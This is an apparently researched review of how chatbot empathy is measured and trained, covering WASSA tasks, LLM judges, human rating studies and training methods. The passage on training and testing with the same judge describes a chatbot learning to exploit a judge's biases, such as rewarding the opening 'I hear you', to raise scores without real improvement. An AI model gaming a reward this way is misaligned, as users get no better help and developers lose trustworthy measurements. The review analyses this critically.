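In 2023, the WASSA shared tasks, the competitions in which teams predicted essay writers' questionnaire scores, added a task on individual conversation turns. Teams predicted crowdworkers' ratings of turns from Empathic Conversations, the chats about distressing news (Barriere, Sedoc and colleagues, 2023, *Findings of WASSA 2023 Shared Task on Empathy, Emotion and Personality Detection*). The ratings covered empathy, strength of emotion, and whether the emotion was positive or negative.

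According to Giorgi and colleagues, the best team's average correlation across the three aspects was 0.758 in 2023 and 0.626 in 2024. The 2024 task used new data, so the lower correlation doesn't show that the systems got worse. On empathy alone, the best of the nine teams in 2024 reached 0.582, while the organisers' fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 0.694.

Even a perfect program could not reach a correlation of 1 with the crowdworkers' ratings, because the ratings contain errors. The highest expected correlation is the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.53, as estimated earlier from agreement within conversations, the limit is about 0.73. Using the higher agreement across the whole collection (an alpha of 0.492) raises the limit to about 0.86. RoBERTa's correlation was therefore fairly close to these limits.

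Xu and Jiang compared trained classifiers with LLM judges on two public collections. One was the Reddit part of EPITOME, with its labels of none, weak and strong. The other was ESConv, in which crowdworkers played people seeking and giving support, with labels for the supporter's strategies. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100:

| Automatic rater | EPITOME | ESConv |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned on the labels | 77.0 | 75.1 |
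| GPT-4, given instructions only | 45.4 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4, also given an example of each label | 45.5 | 61.2 |

Xu and Jiang conclude that language models still struggle to understand empathy, but their comparison gave the classifiers an advantage over GPT-4. The classifiers had trained on 80% of the labelled conversations, so they could learn where these raters drew the line between weak and strong empathy. GPT-4 had to infer that line from a definition and at most one example per label. The classifiers could also match the raters' labels more closely by reproducing their mistakes.

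The GPT-4 in this comparison dates from June 2023, so its low scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. A researcher who has thousands of labels and wants more of the same kind can train a classifier, but should test it again before using it on a different kind of conversation.

### Matching the experts

Kumar and colleagues had three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) answer the same 21 questions about the same 200 conversations as communication experts and crowdworkers. The judges' ratings agreed with one another about as well as the experts' did, with a median alpha of 0.60, so the researchers used only Gemini for the main comparison.

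Gemini was clearly better than the crowd on these questions and probably a little worse than another expert. Its median weighted kappa with the experts was 0.60, compared with 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The comparison with experts slightly favours Gemini, because Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with another individual expert but compared Gemini with the median of all three. A median is steadier than one person's score and therefore easier to agree with. If kappa behaved like a correlation and the median like an average, a fourth expert as good as the other three would reach about 0.68 against the panel, compared with Gemini's 0.60.

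Gemini's reliability also depended on the question. Its kappas with the experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 and were generally higher where the experts agreed with one another. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between expert–expert and expert–Gemini kappas was 0.67, compared with 0.17 between expert–expert and expert–crowd kappas. An LLM judge may therefore work well for counting questions or unsolicited advice, but it is less dependable for deciding whether a reply conveys understanding.

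Kumar and colleagues also list general weaknesses of LLM judges, including scores that change from run to run and wrong answers with plausible explanations. Repeating the rating can reveal unstable scores, but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Predicting a particular user's rating

The experts had low agreement with the people who asked for support, so a model that matched the experts perfectly would too. Gemini's agreement with the experts is therefore no evidence that it can predict how a recipient felt.

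Suh and colleagues tested this more directly on 672 of the SENSE-7 conversations. They call their system a classifier, but it was an LLM judge, GPT-4o, which they gave the whole conversation, definitions of the seven dimensions and a five-point guide. Its target was the user's own ratings, averaged over dimensions and replies. Over ten runs, its scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.369 with the users'. (A Spearman correlation compares rankings instead of the scores themselves.)

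After rounding to five levels, the judge was right 48.7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, but users had rated most conversations highly:

| Level | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Very poor | 5 |
| Poor | 15 |
| Neutral | 48 |
| Good | 290 |
| Very good | 314 |

A program that ignored the text and always answered "very good" would match the user's rating 46.7% of the time. Suh and colleagues also describe the judge's errors as small because 96.0% of its answers were within one level of the user's, but always answering "good" would put 97.0% within one level. The correlation of 0.369 is more informative, because a constant answer cannot rank conversations. GPT-4o's ratings partly tracked which chats users found more empathetic, but too weakly to stand in for an individual's rating.

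The 2024 WASSA task produced a similar contrast. Teams predicted outsiders' ratings of turns reasonably well, but the best correlation with the conversation partner's rating was 0.193, which was not statistically significant. The comparison isn't quite fair because each person rated their partner only once per conversation, which left teams far fewer examples to learn from, and because the test set had only 67 conversations.

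A stronger model could make better use of the text, but some of what determines a user's rating isn't in it. Suppose two users send the same message and receive the same reply. One rates it 5 because it is what they hoped for, and the other rates it 2 because they had already tried the suggestion. A model given only the conversation has no basis for scoring the two differently, and its best compromise, 3.5, is off by 1.5 points for both. It would need more information about each user, such as their mood or how they had rated earlier replies.

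### Choosing the more empathetic of two replies

Shi and colleagues tested automatic raters on an easier task. GPT-4o wrote two replies to each message, one empathetic and one colder, with similar length and practical content. GPT-4o-mini added a short neutral reply. Some messages described everyday troubles, while others contained a factual question with a known answer. Three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the median determined which reply in a pair counted as more empathetic. The researchers then checked how often each automatic rater put the replies in the same order:

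| Automatic rater | Empathetic or colder reply of similar length | Empathetic or short neutral reply | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 98.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 99.7% | 79.7% |
| Trained five-level classifier | 60.7% | 90.7% | 75.7% |
| SocioT Warmth | 50.7% | 11.7% | 31.2% |

The means are Shi and colleagues' headline results, usually rounded to 0.78 for GPT-4o, 0.80 for Gemini and 0.31 for SocioT Warmth. Each mean combines a very easy comparison with a hard one. Because the neutral replies are short, a program that always chose the longer reply would get almost every empathetic–neutral pair right, and about half of the others by chance. Its mean would be around 75%, close to the scores of the two LLM judges. The judges' near-perfect results on the empathetic–neutral pairs are therefore weak evidence that they recognise empathy.

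The results for similar-length replies are more informative, but they depend on Shi and colleagues' decision to count near-ties as disagreements. If a judge orders 57 of 100 pairs correctly, gives equal scores in 30 and gets 13 wrong, its agreement under this rule is 57%, which looks barely better than chance. Leaving out the ties would give 57 ÷ 70, or 81%. The rule may make LLM judges look worse, because a judge limited to whole-number scores from 1 to 5 will often produce ties, whereas the classifier's decimal scores can separate replies that are almost equal.

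The treatment of ties can greatly change how often LLM judges appear to agree, so an agreement figure means little unless researchers say how they handled them. *MindTailor* (2026), which develops personalised emotional support, used LLM judges to compare pairs of replies. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed on 66% of comparisons when ties counted as an answer, and on 82% of those where both chose a winner.

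Shi and colleagues report that people agreed more about which of two replies was more empathetic than about the scores themselves. This is plausible, since differences in how strictly people rate affect the scores but not the order. But their data support it only indirectly. No participant rated both replies in a pair, so the researchers had to infer the order from different people's scores. If stricter people happened to rate the more empathetic reply, its median score could match or fall below the other's. Some of the automatic raters' apparent mistakes on the similar-length pairs may therefore be noise in the human ratings.

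The trained raters provide better evidence that ordering replies and predicting scores are separate skills. Shi and colleagues trained one version only to predict human scores, and another to also score a more empathetic rewrite of a reply above a less empathetic one. The extra training lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.82 to 0.69, but overall agreement on pairs stayed at about 78%. Either version could be used to choose between two replies, but the first is better for judging whether a reply deserves a 3 or a 4.

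The meaning of those scores is less clear because the training data combined outsiders' ratings of turns, SENSE-7 users' ratings of replies and essay writers' reports of their own feelings, all converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The scores therefore mix perceived empathy with felt empathy and cannot replace a direct measure of either.

### Length, wording and the judge's own style

SocioT Warmth was right only 11.7% of the time against the short neutral replies. This is far worse than chance, which suggests that it was responding to something other than empathy. Shi and colleagues investigated by scoring eight handwritten replies. "Just OK." scored highest, at 0.187, and the longest reply, which expressed sympathy and offered to listen, scored lowest, at 0.091. Length can't fully explain the scores, since "Very Good." scored only 0.099, but a researcher who uses this metric to compare two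 chatbots should first check that their replies are about equally long.

Warmth scores also vary with wording. Cheng and colleagues found that high-scoring texts contained more personal pronouns, especially "you", and more positive language, while low-scoring texts had more articles, long words and long sentences. A perceptive but formal reply could therefore score lower than a chatty one that said nothing useful.

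LLM judges can make subtler versions of the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues suggest that when two replies differ little in empathy, a judge may score them on fluency, politeness or length instead. They tried to prevent this by balancing the replies' lengths and toning down stock apologies and reassurance. A developer could also test a judge by adding "I'm so sorry you're going through this" to a reply congratulating someone on a promotion. If the score rises, the judge is rewarding the phrase even where it doesn't fit.

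A judge may also favour writing that resembles its own. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which is not about empathy, describes a way to check for this. People score a sample of the same texts, and researchers compare the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores for each model family. Suppose a GPT judge gives GPT replies an average of 4.2 and Claude replies 3.9, while people give both 3.8. The judge scores GPT 0.4 points higher than people do and Claude 0.1 points higher, so it favours GPT by 0.3 points. Without the human scores, researchers couldn't tell whether GPT scored higher because of this bias or because its replies were better.

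In Shi and colleagues' test, GPT-4o wrote both replies in every similar-length pair, so a general preference for its own style would not have helped it choose. Gemini, which wrote none of them, did slightly better. But the test included no replies by people, and Kumar and colleagues' conversations included none by chatbots, so neither study can show whether an LLM judge is fair when it compares a chatbot with a person. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM judges tended to overrate counselling replies written by models.

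Comparing two judges' scores can show when a result depends on the choice of judge. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to score the empathy of medical explanations written by language models. An effect of age appeared in GPT-4o's scores but was not statistically significant in Claude's. This is a reason to doubt the effect, but it doesn't prove that the judges differed, because Claude's scores might have shown a weaker version of it.

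### Training and testing with the same judge

These faults matter more when a developer trains a chatbot to raise the judge's score. Suppose a judge gives an extra half-point to any reply that opens with "I hear you". Training will make that opening more common, and the average score could rise by up to half a point even if users notice no improvement. If the developer then tests the chatbot with the same judge, the test will also show the gain.

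A different judge offers some protection, but language models trained on similar text may share the same preference. High agreement between judges can't rule this out.

Choosing a prompt can cause a milder form of the problem. Shi and colleagues tried five prompts for GPT-4o and kept the one that agreed best with people's ratings of counselling replies, with a weighted kappa of 0.764. Because they used the same ratings to choose the prompt and to measure its agreement, the figure is probably a little too high. Setting aside some ratings for a final check would avoid this.

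A judge that agreed well with people about ordinary replies before training may still misjudge replies that training has shaped to exploit its biases. Once training is done, the developer therefore needs people whose ratings were not used in it to rate the chatbot's new replies and show whether it seems more empathetic.

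## Are language models already rated more empathetic than people?

When raters don't know who wrote a reply, they usually find a language model's replies more empathetic than a person's. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews of such comparisons. AI was rated more empathetic in all 19 results in one review and in 13 of the 15 studies in the other.

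Their own comparison used 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Twenty-seven freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote 303. The freelancers were asked to write as a close friend and to give the most empathetic reply they could. Another 500 people each rated four to eight replies on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them. Human replies averaged 3.71, Llama's 4.14, GPT-4 Turbo's 4.18 and Qwen's 4.20.

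Length doesn't explain the gap. The freelancers' replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's and more than Llama's (147) or Qwen's (166).

### Ten tactics and one template

To see what the replies had in common, Gueorguieva and colleagues sorted their wording into ten "tactics". The examples here are invented replies to the user whose mother takes blood pressure tablets:

| Tactic | Example | In the models' template? |
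|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear this." | Yes |
| Validation | "Anyone would be upset." | Yes |
| Empowerment | "You're strong enough to handle this." | Yes |
| Paraphrasing | "You hate seeing her so dizzy." | Yes |
| Reappraisal | "The tablets are the problem, not your care for her." | Yes |
| Information | "A different drug may suit her better." | Yes |
| Advice | "Ring her pharmacist today." | Yes |
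| Self-disclosure | "My mum had the same trouble." | No |
| Assistance | "I can sit with her tomorrow." | No |
| Questioning | "How long has she felt like this?" | No |

Three coders labelled 100 replies with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, and one of them then labelled the rest. Each reply became a sequence of tactics, and most of the models' sequences opened in the same way:

1. an optional emotional expression
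2. paraphrasing, validation or both, in any order
3. an optional emotional expression or piece of empowerment
4. advice, information or more paraphrasing

After the opening, the full template allows up to two more rounds. Each begins with validation, emotional expression, empowerment or reappraisal, then returns to advice, information or paraphrasing. The whole of the warm, correct reply about the tablets fits the opening, and the warm, dangerous reply also fits the template.

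Gueorguieva and colleagues then tested the template on replies to another 1,000 Reddit posts, using newer models and each post's most upvoted human comment of at least 100 words. This time a language model labelled the tactics.

| Writer | Replies that fit the opening | Replies that fit the full template | Share of a fitting reply that the full template covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology graduates | 61.0% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
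| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit commenters | 11.7% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 61.9% | 59.9% | 81.1% |

After the opening, the full template doesn't restrict the order of its seven tactics, because any order can be split into rounds of the kind it describes. A reply that opens in the right way therefore fails to match only if it includes self-disclosure, an offer of assistance or a question. This helps explain the low figure for Reddit commenters, 68.2% of whom shared something about themselves. Only 17.2% of the freelancers' replies did so, and none of the replies from the first three models did. The models' replies differ from people's mainly in how they begin and in what they leave out.

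### What raters might be rewarding

Gueorguieva and colleagues did not test whether the template the models' replies followed caused their high ratings. The freelancers used its main elements almost as often, with paraphrasing in 91.0% of their replies and advice in 88.6%, yet they scored lower. One could test this by comparing ratings for the 40% of the freelancers' replies that fit the template with ratings for the 60% that don't. If the two groups scored the same, raters were probably responding to something else, such as fluency or how well each paraphrase captured the problem.

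Advice alone is unlikely to explain why AI replies can seem more empathetic than people's. The first three models gave advice in 89% to 99% of their replies, but in the experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, AI offered fewer practical suggestions than people did and its replies still made recipients feel more heard.

The ratings may also be too high for replies that follow a template, because each rater saw only a handful of replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the pattern after repeated use. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening might tire of an opening that seems kind on first reading.

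### Why people's replies score lower

The Lend an Ear study suggests that many people feel concern but do not put it into words. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people each hold three four-minute chats with a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or whose relative had cancer. LLM judges scored the participants on the three helpful and three unhelpful kinds of wording. Afterwards, 87% of participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the LLM judges rated only 9% as having done so effectively. Two questionnaires about participants' general empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in the judges' scores.

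People can improve quickly with coaching. Of the participants who received feedback from an AI coach after a chat, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 2.9% of those who received no feedback. The coach's average effect was about 2.9 points, on a scale where first conversations had ranged from −11 to 12. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an outside reader would prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time, but their own regression suggests that readers choose the higher-scoring conversation only about 58% of the time when the scores differ by 2.9 points.

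These participants improved without copying the models' template. A pattern similar to the template's opening appeared in 12.5% of all conversations, close to the rate for Reddit commenters, and it did not become steadily more common with coaching. The template therefore isn't the only way to score well.

Kumar and colleagues also had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, play the supporter. The models scored highly, but their messages were much more alike than people's. Some of that similarity is unsurprising, because the researchers ran each model 20 times per scenario, while the human conversations came from many different people. The highest-scoring human conversations were also more alike than typical ones, so replies that meet these criteria may tend to be similar whoever writes them.

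### A live conversation with the opposite result

In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) found that people rated chatbots as less empathetic than human partners. They analysed 155 conversations, 96 with a chatbot and 59 between two people. As in Empathic Conversations, crowdworkers read a news article and then discussed it with their partner. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and were instructed to act like a highly empathetic person and write no more than two sentences at a time.

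Participants then rated whether their partner had "genuine empathy" on a scale from 1 to 7. Human partners averaged 5.42 and chatbots 4.04. Chatbots also scored lower on three narrower aspects of empathy, each rated from 0 to 4. The gap was widest for sharing the participant's emotions (2.37 for people and 1.62 for chatbots) and narrowest for seeing the participant's point of view (2.66 and 2.33). Participants felt about equally close to both kinds of partner.

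Liu and colleagues also report that chatbots scored higher on the overall quality of the conversation, which only the 2024 participants rated, from 1 to 5. The regressions behind this result control for perceived empathy, so they compare chatbots and people who seemed equally empathetic. The smallest advantage they report for chatbots is about 1.05 points, and it shrinks by 0.18 for each extra point of general empathy. If the regression used the raw empathy ratings, the 1.05 applies to a partner with an empathy rating of 0, which is below the bottom of the scale. For a partner rated 5, the advantage would be only 0.15. Coming across as unempathetic seems to have lowered quality ratings less for chatbots than for people, but chatbots' average lead on quality may have been small or absent.

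It is unclear whether the chatbots' messages were really less empathetic. GPT-4o rated the transcripts without being told which speakers were chatbots, and it also scored people higher than chatbots (4.98 versus 4.10). But its scores barely correlated with the participants' (0.07). A simpler program, trained on word use in Empathic Conversations, found no difference between people and chatbots. Classifiers based on EPITOME scored chatbots higher on emotional reactions and people higher on interpretations, which include accounts of one's own similar experience.

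### What an AI label does

In the conversations Liu and colleagues studied, "Bot:" appeared before each of the chatbot's messages. Such a label can change how people react to the same words.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin and colleagues separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who it was labelled as coming from. Each recipient read a reply to their own problem, written by either Bing Chat or another person, and was told either the truth about who wrote it or the opposite. The AI and human replies were of similar length. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean teaching page on statistics, reruns the analysis with the published data from 455 recipients. On a seven-point scale of feeling heard, replies written by AI averaged 5.74 and those written by people 5.17. Replies labelled as human averaged 5.81 and those labelled as AI 5.13.

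The label had about the same effect whoever had really written the reply, so these figures imply roughly the following averages:

| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Written by a person | 5.5 | 4.8 |

When replies were labeled truthfully, the AI's were rated 5.4 and the person's 5.5, which is almost equal. Wakslak says in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects essentially cancel out. The human writers had no special training, so skilled writers might have been rated higher than the AI. The label mattered less to people who felt positively about AI.

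Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered recipients' sense of connection with the writer by 0.93 points, but lowered their rating of how accurately the reply captured what they had said by only 0.32. AI authorship itself raised the same two ratings by 0.64 and 0.69. An honestly labelled AI reply would therefore score about 0.3 points lower than a person's on connection and about 0.4 points higher on accuracy.

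Believing that AI was even partly involved can lower people's ratings of empathy. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathetic when its label named AI as the author than when it named a human. The difference was almost the same (0.26) when the label credited a human working with AI. The Lend an Ear study did not test labels, but Kumar and colleagues cite the label effect as one reason to teach people empathic communication skills instead of leaving emotional support to chatbots.

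### Why the two studies disagree

The template study and *The Illusion of Empathy* differ in at least six ways:

| | Template study | *The Illusion of Empathy* |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | An outsider | The conversation partner |
| Material | One reply to a personal problem | A live chat about a news article |
| Length | Model replies averaging 147 to 234 words | Chatbot messages of one or two sentences |
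| Chatbot's identity | Hidden | Shown by "Bot:" |
| Human comparison | Psychology graduates | Crowdworkers |
| Question | How empathetic the reply was | Whether the partner had "genuine empathy" |

Knowing that the partner was a chatbot probably explains only part of the conflict. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, an AI label lowered ratings by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, about half of the 1.38-point gap that Liu and colleagues found. Other studies also found AI ahead when raters knew which replies it had written. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) disclosed who had written each reply, and outsiders still rated AI's as more compassionate.

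The question's wording may have made the label more damaging, because "genuine empathy" raises doubts about whether software can feel anything. In the narrower ratings, the gap was more than twice as wide for sharing emotions as for seeing the participant's point of view, which fits this explanation. By contrast, outsiders in the template study only had to judge the reply itself.

Live conversation doesn't always make people dislike AI support. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026), participants talked with a human or an AI about real slights and rude encounters. They expected less empathy from AI, but the AI exceeded their expectations by more than the human support givers did. Participants who talked with the AI also worried less about being judged. However, a chatbot can exceed a low expectation and still seem less empathetic than a person, so these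 results don't rule out an effect of live conversation.

The two-sentence limit may have mattered more. The better-liked replies paraphrased someone's problem, validated their feelings and offered help in the same message, which is hard to do in two sentences. The chatbot was also instructed to greet people by asking about the article rather than how they were feeling. No study here varied message length or the number of turns while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is untested.

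The models were rated more empathetic than psychology graduates but less empathetic than crowdworkers, which seems backwards because the graduates ought to be harder to beat. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that AI outscored even trained crisis responders. The crowdworkers did have one advantage, because they and their partners had just read the same upsetting story and could plausibly share a reaction to it.

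The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of a visible label, a question about real feeling and very short messages. Researchers could test this by having one chatbot hold live conversations with and without the label and the length limit. Participants would rate both the messages and whether their partner really cared. If the label lowered only the rating of caring, the two studies would have been measuring different things.

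### Rating a reply and wanting its source

People can prefer the wording of a reply and still wish it had come from someone else. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies that tested this, with every reply truthfully labeled as human or AI. In the first three, participants imagined situations such as arriving to find that their father had died. For each situation, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply from that source. In the fourth, they described six experiences of their own, chose a source for each, and later received replies to one or two of them.

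| Study | Participants | Human source chosen | AI's lead in rated empathy (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replies by student research assistants | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 (overall quality) |
| 2. The same kind of replies, new participants | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3. Human replies selected for quality | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4. Participants' own experiences | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The preference for people was consistent but modest. In the fourth study, 48% of participants chose a human most of the time, 26% chose AI most of the time and the rest split their choices evenly. Some participants may have alternated out of curiosity, which would bring the split between human and AI choices closer to even.

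AI's lead in ratings fell to 0.18 when the human replies came from crisis responders and other strong writers. Better human writing probably contributed to the drop, but it may not account for all of it because the situations also changed in that study.

The ratings of AI and human replies are also hard to compare because participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen, so the AI replies were mostly about situations for which they had wanted AI. Someone who turned to AI for a work problem and to a person for a bereavement might rate the AI reply higher because the work problem was easier to answer well. Yin and colleagues avoided this by assigning the source, and they found that people rated honestly labelled AI and human replies nearly equally. The evidence that people prefer AI's wording even when they know its source is therefore weaker than the evidence that they often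 choose a person.

People may choose a human over AI because human attention takes effort, which can signal that the recipient matters. Wenger and colleagues found that replies which seemed more effortful also seemed more empathetic, and in two of the studies this link was significantly stronger for human writers. But participants thought AI had put in more effort than people had. They may have answered as if the AI were human, or taken a long and detailed reply as a sign of effort. AI replies did not reliably feel more authentic than the better human replies or make participants feel more connected to the writer.

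People rate a message after reading it, so their ratings may not match their choice beforehand of who should respond. The worried user might give a chatbot's reply a 5 and a sister's clumsy text a 3, and still want to hear from the sister, who knows their mother and can come round. A developer who trains on ratings can improve the chatbot's wording but can't give it those advantages.

The human writers in these four studies were strangers to the people they answered. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that people might accept a less empathetic reply from a close friend because of the relationship. Wenger adds that AI may be most valuable when no person is available. In that situation, people would not be choosing between the two decks.

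## How are models trained to seem more empathetic, and does it work?

Developers mainly use three methods to make a chat model seem more empathetic. They can train it to imitate empathetic replies, train it on people's choices between replies, or have it write its own replies and reinforce the ones that get a high empathy score. A higher score on the measure used in training is weak evidence that people would notice a difference.

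### Imitating empathetic replies

To train a model by imitation, a developer fine-tunes it on messages paired with good replies. Training lowers a measure of error called the loss. For each token in a reply, the loss is −ln(the probability the model gave that token). If the next token after "That must be" is "hard" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69. But the loss does not measure how a reader would feel, and a thoughtful reply in different words would count as a mistake.

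EmpatheticDialogues, a set of crowdworker conversations from Rashkin and colleagues, was an early source of empathetic examples for models to imitate. People rated chatbots trained on it as more empathetic than chatbots trained only on general internet conversation. Warmth fine-tuning also trains models by imitation, using replies rewritten to sound warmer.

More recent collections often contain replies written by a stronger language model. BN, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *The Pursuit of Empathy*, used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to build TIDE, a set of 10,000 short exchanges, 20 with each of 500 fictional people who have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The replies were meant to recognise the person's emotion, present their distress as normal and offer supportive reflection. A clinical psychologist on the team reviewed the material.

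The researchers fine-tuned eight small models on TIDE and asked 116 people to rate the empathy of replies to six messages on a scale of 1 to 5. The paper's abstract says that fine-tuning generally improves perceived empathy, but these ratings do not support that. In 48 comparisons between a model before and after fine-tuning, the original version won 26 and the fine-tuned version won 22, about what chance would produce. The original versions did better on two of the six messages, the fine-tuned versions did better on two, and they tied on the other two.

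Fine-tuned replies scored higher on automatic measures of similarity to Claude's replies, but the models had been trained to imitate Claude. BN and colleagues suspect that some of the smallest models overlearned affirming phrases and became worse at responding to complicated feelings.

Claude's own replies beat the small models' in 72 of 96 comparisons. The researchers take this as a sign that small models may have an "empathy ceiling". But Claude had an advantage, because its prompt included each person's background. When one man wrote that he was angry at "her" for leaving him alone, Claude suggested a support group for widowers, while several small models told him to talk to her. Many of the small models' replies in the survey also stopped mid-sentence, while Claude's were complete.

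Imitating replies that draw on hidden background could teach a model to invent details. One small model answered the same message by recommending a support group for South Asian women with PTSD. The researchers also screened raters partly on whether their ratings agreed with a language model's, which may have excluded people with different tastes.

### Learning from preferences

Preference training relies on a reward model that learns from people's choices between replies. The Bradley-Terry formula turns its scores for two replies into the probability that a reader prefers reply A to reply B:

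P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point higher, the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1) = 1 ÷ 1.37, or 73%.

| Score gap | Chance that the reader prefers the higher-scoring reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Only the difference between a reward model's scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike a crowdworker's rating of 4 out of 5.

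To train the reward model, the developer adjusts its weights to make the choices people made more probable. Suppose the reward model scores a warm reply at 0.2 and a plain one at 0.7, but a reader prefers the warm one. The formula gives this choice a probability of 38%, so the loss is −ln(0.38) = 0.97. If training raises the warm reply's score to 1 and lowers the plain one's to 0, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31.

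Developers usually train the chat model on these scores minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chat model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

### Microsoft's expert adapters

Shayegani and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, wanted to match a model's empathy to the user's task. They used the SENSE-7 conversations, in which people said how much empathy they wanted before each chat and rated the chatbot afterwards. The researchers grouped the eight tasks into four clusters:

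- distressing, social and personal situations
- learning skills
- problems at work, careers and self-improvement
- work assignments and writing

The 672 available conversations were too few for training, so the researchers generated more. GPT-4o wrote opening questions for each cluster, using real conversations as examples. Llama 3, a small model with 8 billion parameters, then wrote both sides of each conversation. The researchers discarded chats in which it produced nonsense or mixed up the two roles.

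Next, GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's side of each conversation twice, once to be empathetic and once not. Two of the researchers designed the empathetic style for each cluster. For learning skills, the style was excited and encouraging. For distressing situations, GPT-4o was told to validate the user's feelings before offering solutions. Its instructions also suggested telling users that "the situation is not as bad as they think", without first checking whether that was true. A model trained on such replies might reassure someone whose situation was as bad as they feared.

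The researchers then trained an adapter for each cluster to imitate the empathetic versions. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights in the original model, about 16.8 million in total, an adapter of the size they used adds two narrow grids totaling about 262,000 weights. A developer can therefore keep one copy of the model and switch between several adapters.

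### How the reward models learned to score empathy

Shayegani and colleagues also trained reward models, but used them only to evaluate the adapters. The task-specific version learned from three versions of each real conversation: the original, the empathetic rewrite and the non-empathetic rewrite. Its loss has three parts:

loss = (s − r)² − ln[e^(βs₊) ÷ (e^(βs₊) + e^(βr) + e^(βs₋))] − ln[e^(βr) ÷ (e^(βr) + e^(βs₋))]

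Here *r* is the user's rating of the original conversation, rescaled to 0–1, and *s* is the reward model's prediction of *r*. The model's scores for the empathetic and non-empathetic rewrites are *s₊* and *s₋*, and β controls how much a gap between scores matters.

The first part penalises wrong predictions of the user's rating. The second extends the Bradley-Terry model to three options and is lower when the empathetic rewrite scores above the other two versions. The third is lower when the original scores above the non-empathetic rewrite. With β = 1, a rating of 0.5, a prediction of 0.6, and scores of 0.8 for the empathetic rewrite and 0.3 for the non-empathetic one, the three parts are 0.01, 0.85 and 0.60. Raising the empathetic rewrite's score to 1 would lower the second part to 0.74.

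No user rated the rewrites. The researchers assumed that their empathetic style was better than the original and built that assumption into the loss, so a high score from this model means a conversation resembles the style they designed, which users may or may not prefer.

### Who measured the 72.66%?

In the paper's main result, the adapters reduced the average gap between desired and perceived empathy from 0.49 to 0.12. Shayegani and colleagues report this as an average reduction of 72.66% across tasks. Users rated the perceived empathy of the original chatbots, but the researchers' own reward model estimated it for the adapters, so no one knows whether users would have noticed the improvement.

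This comparison used a general reward model trained only to predict users' ratings. Its predictions correlated with those ratings at 0.43, so it captured some of what users valued but missed most of the variation in their ratings. It also scored replies from models the SENSE-7 users had never talked to.

The gap is hard to interpret because users stated how much empathy they wanted on a scale from minimal to high, but rated the empathy they received from very poor to very good. Someone who wanted little empathy and thought the chatbot handled this very well would show a large gap despite being satisfied, and closing that gap could make the chatbot worse for them.

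The task-specific scores have a different weakness. These are the results for Llama 3 in distressing, social and personal situations:

| Measure | Unchanged model | With a system prompt | With an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o's score (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons won, as judged by a preference model | 3% | 26% | 71% |

The reward model had learned to score the empathetic rewrites highly, and the adapters had learned to imitate those rewrites, so the adapters' high scores show that the imitation worked. The gain was smaller when GPT-4o did the scoring, but it had written the rewrites, so it was not an independent judge either. Shayegani and colleagues acknowledge that they still need human evaluation to find out whether users are more satisfied.

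### Adapters and system prompts in long conversations

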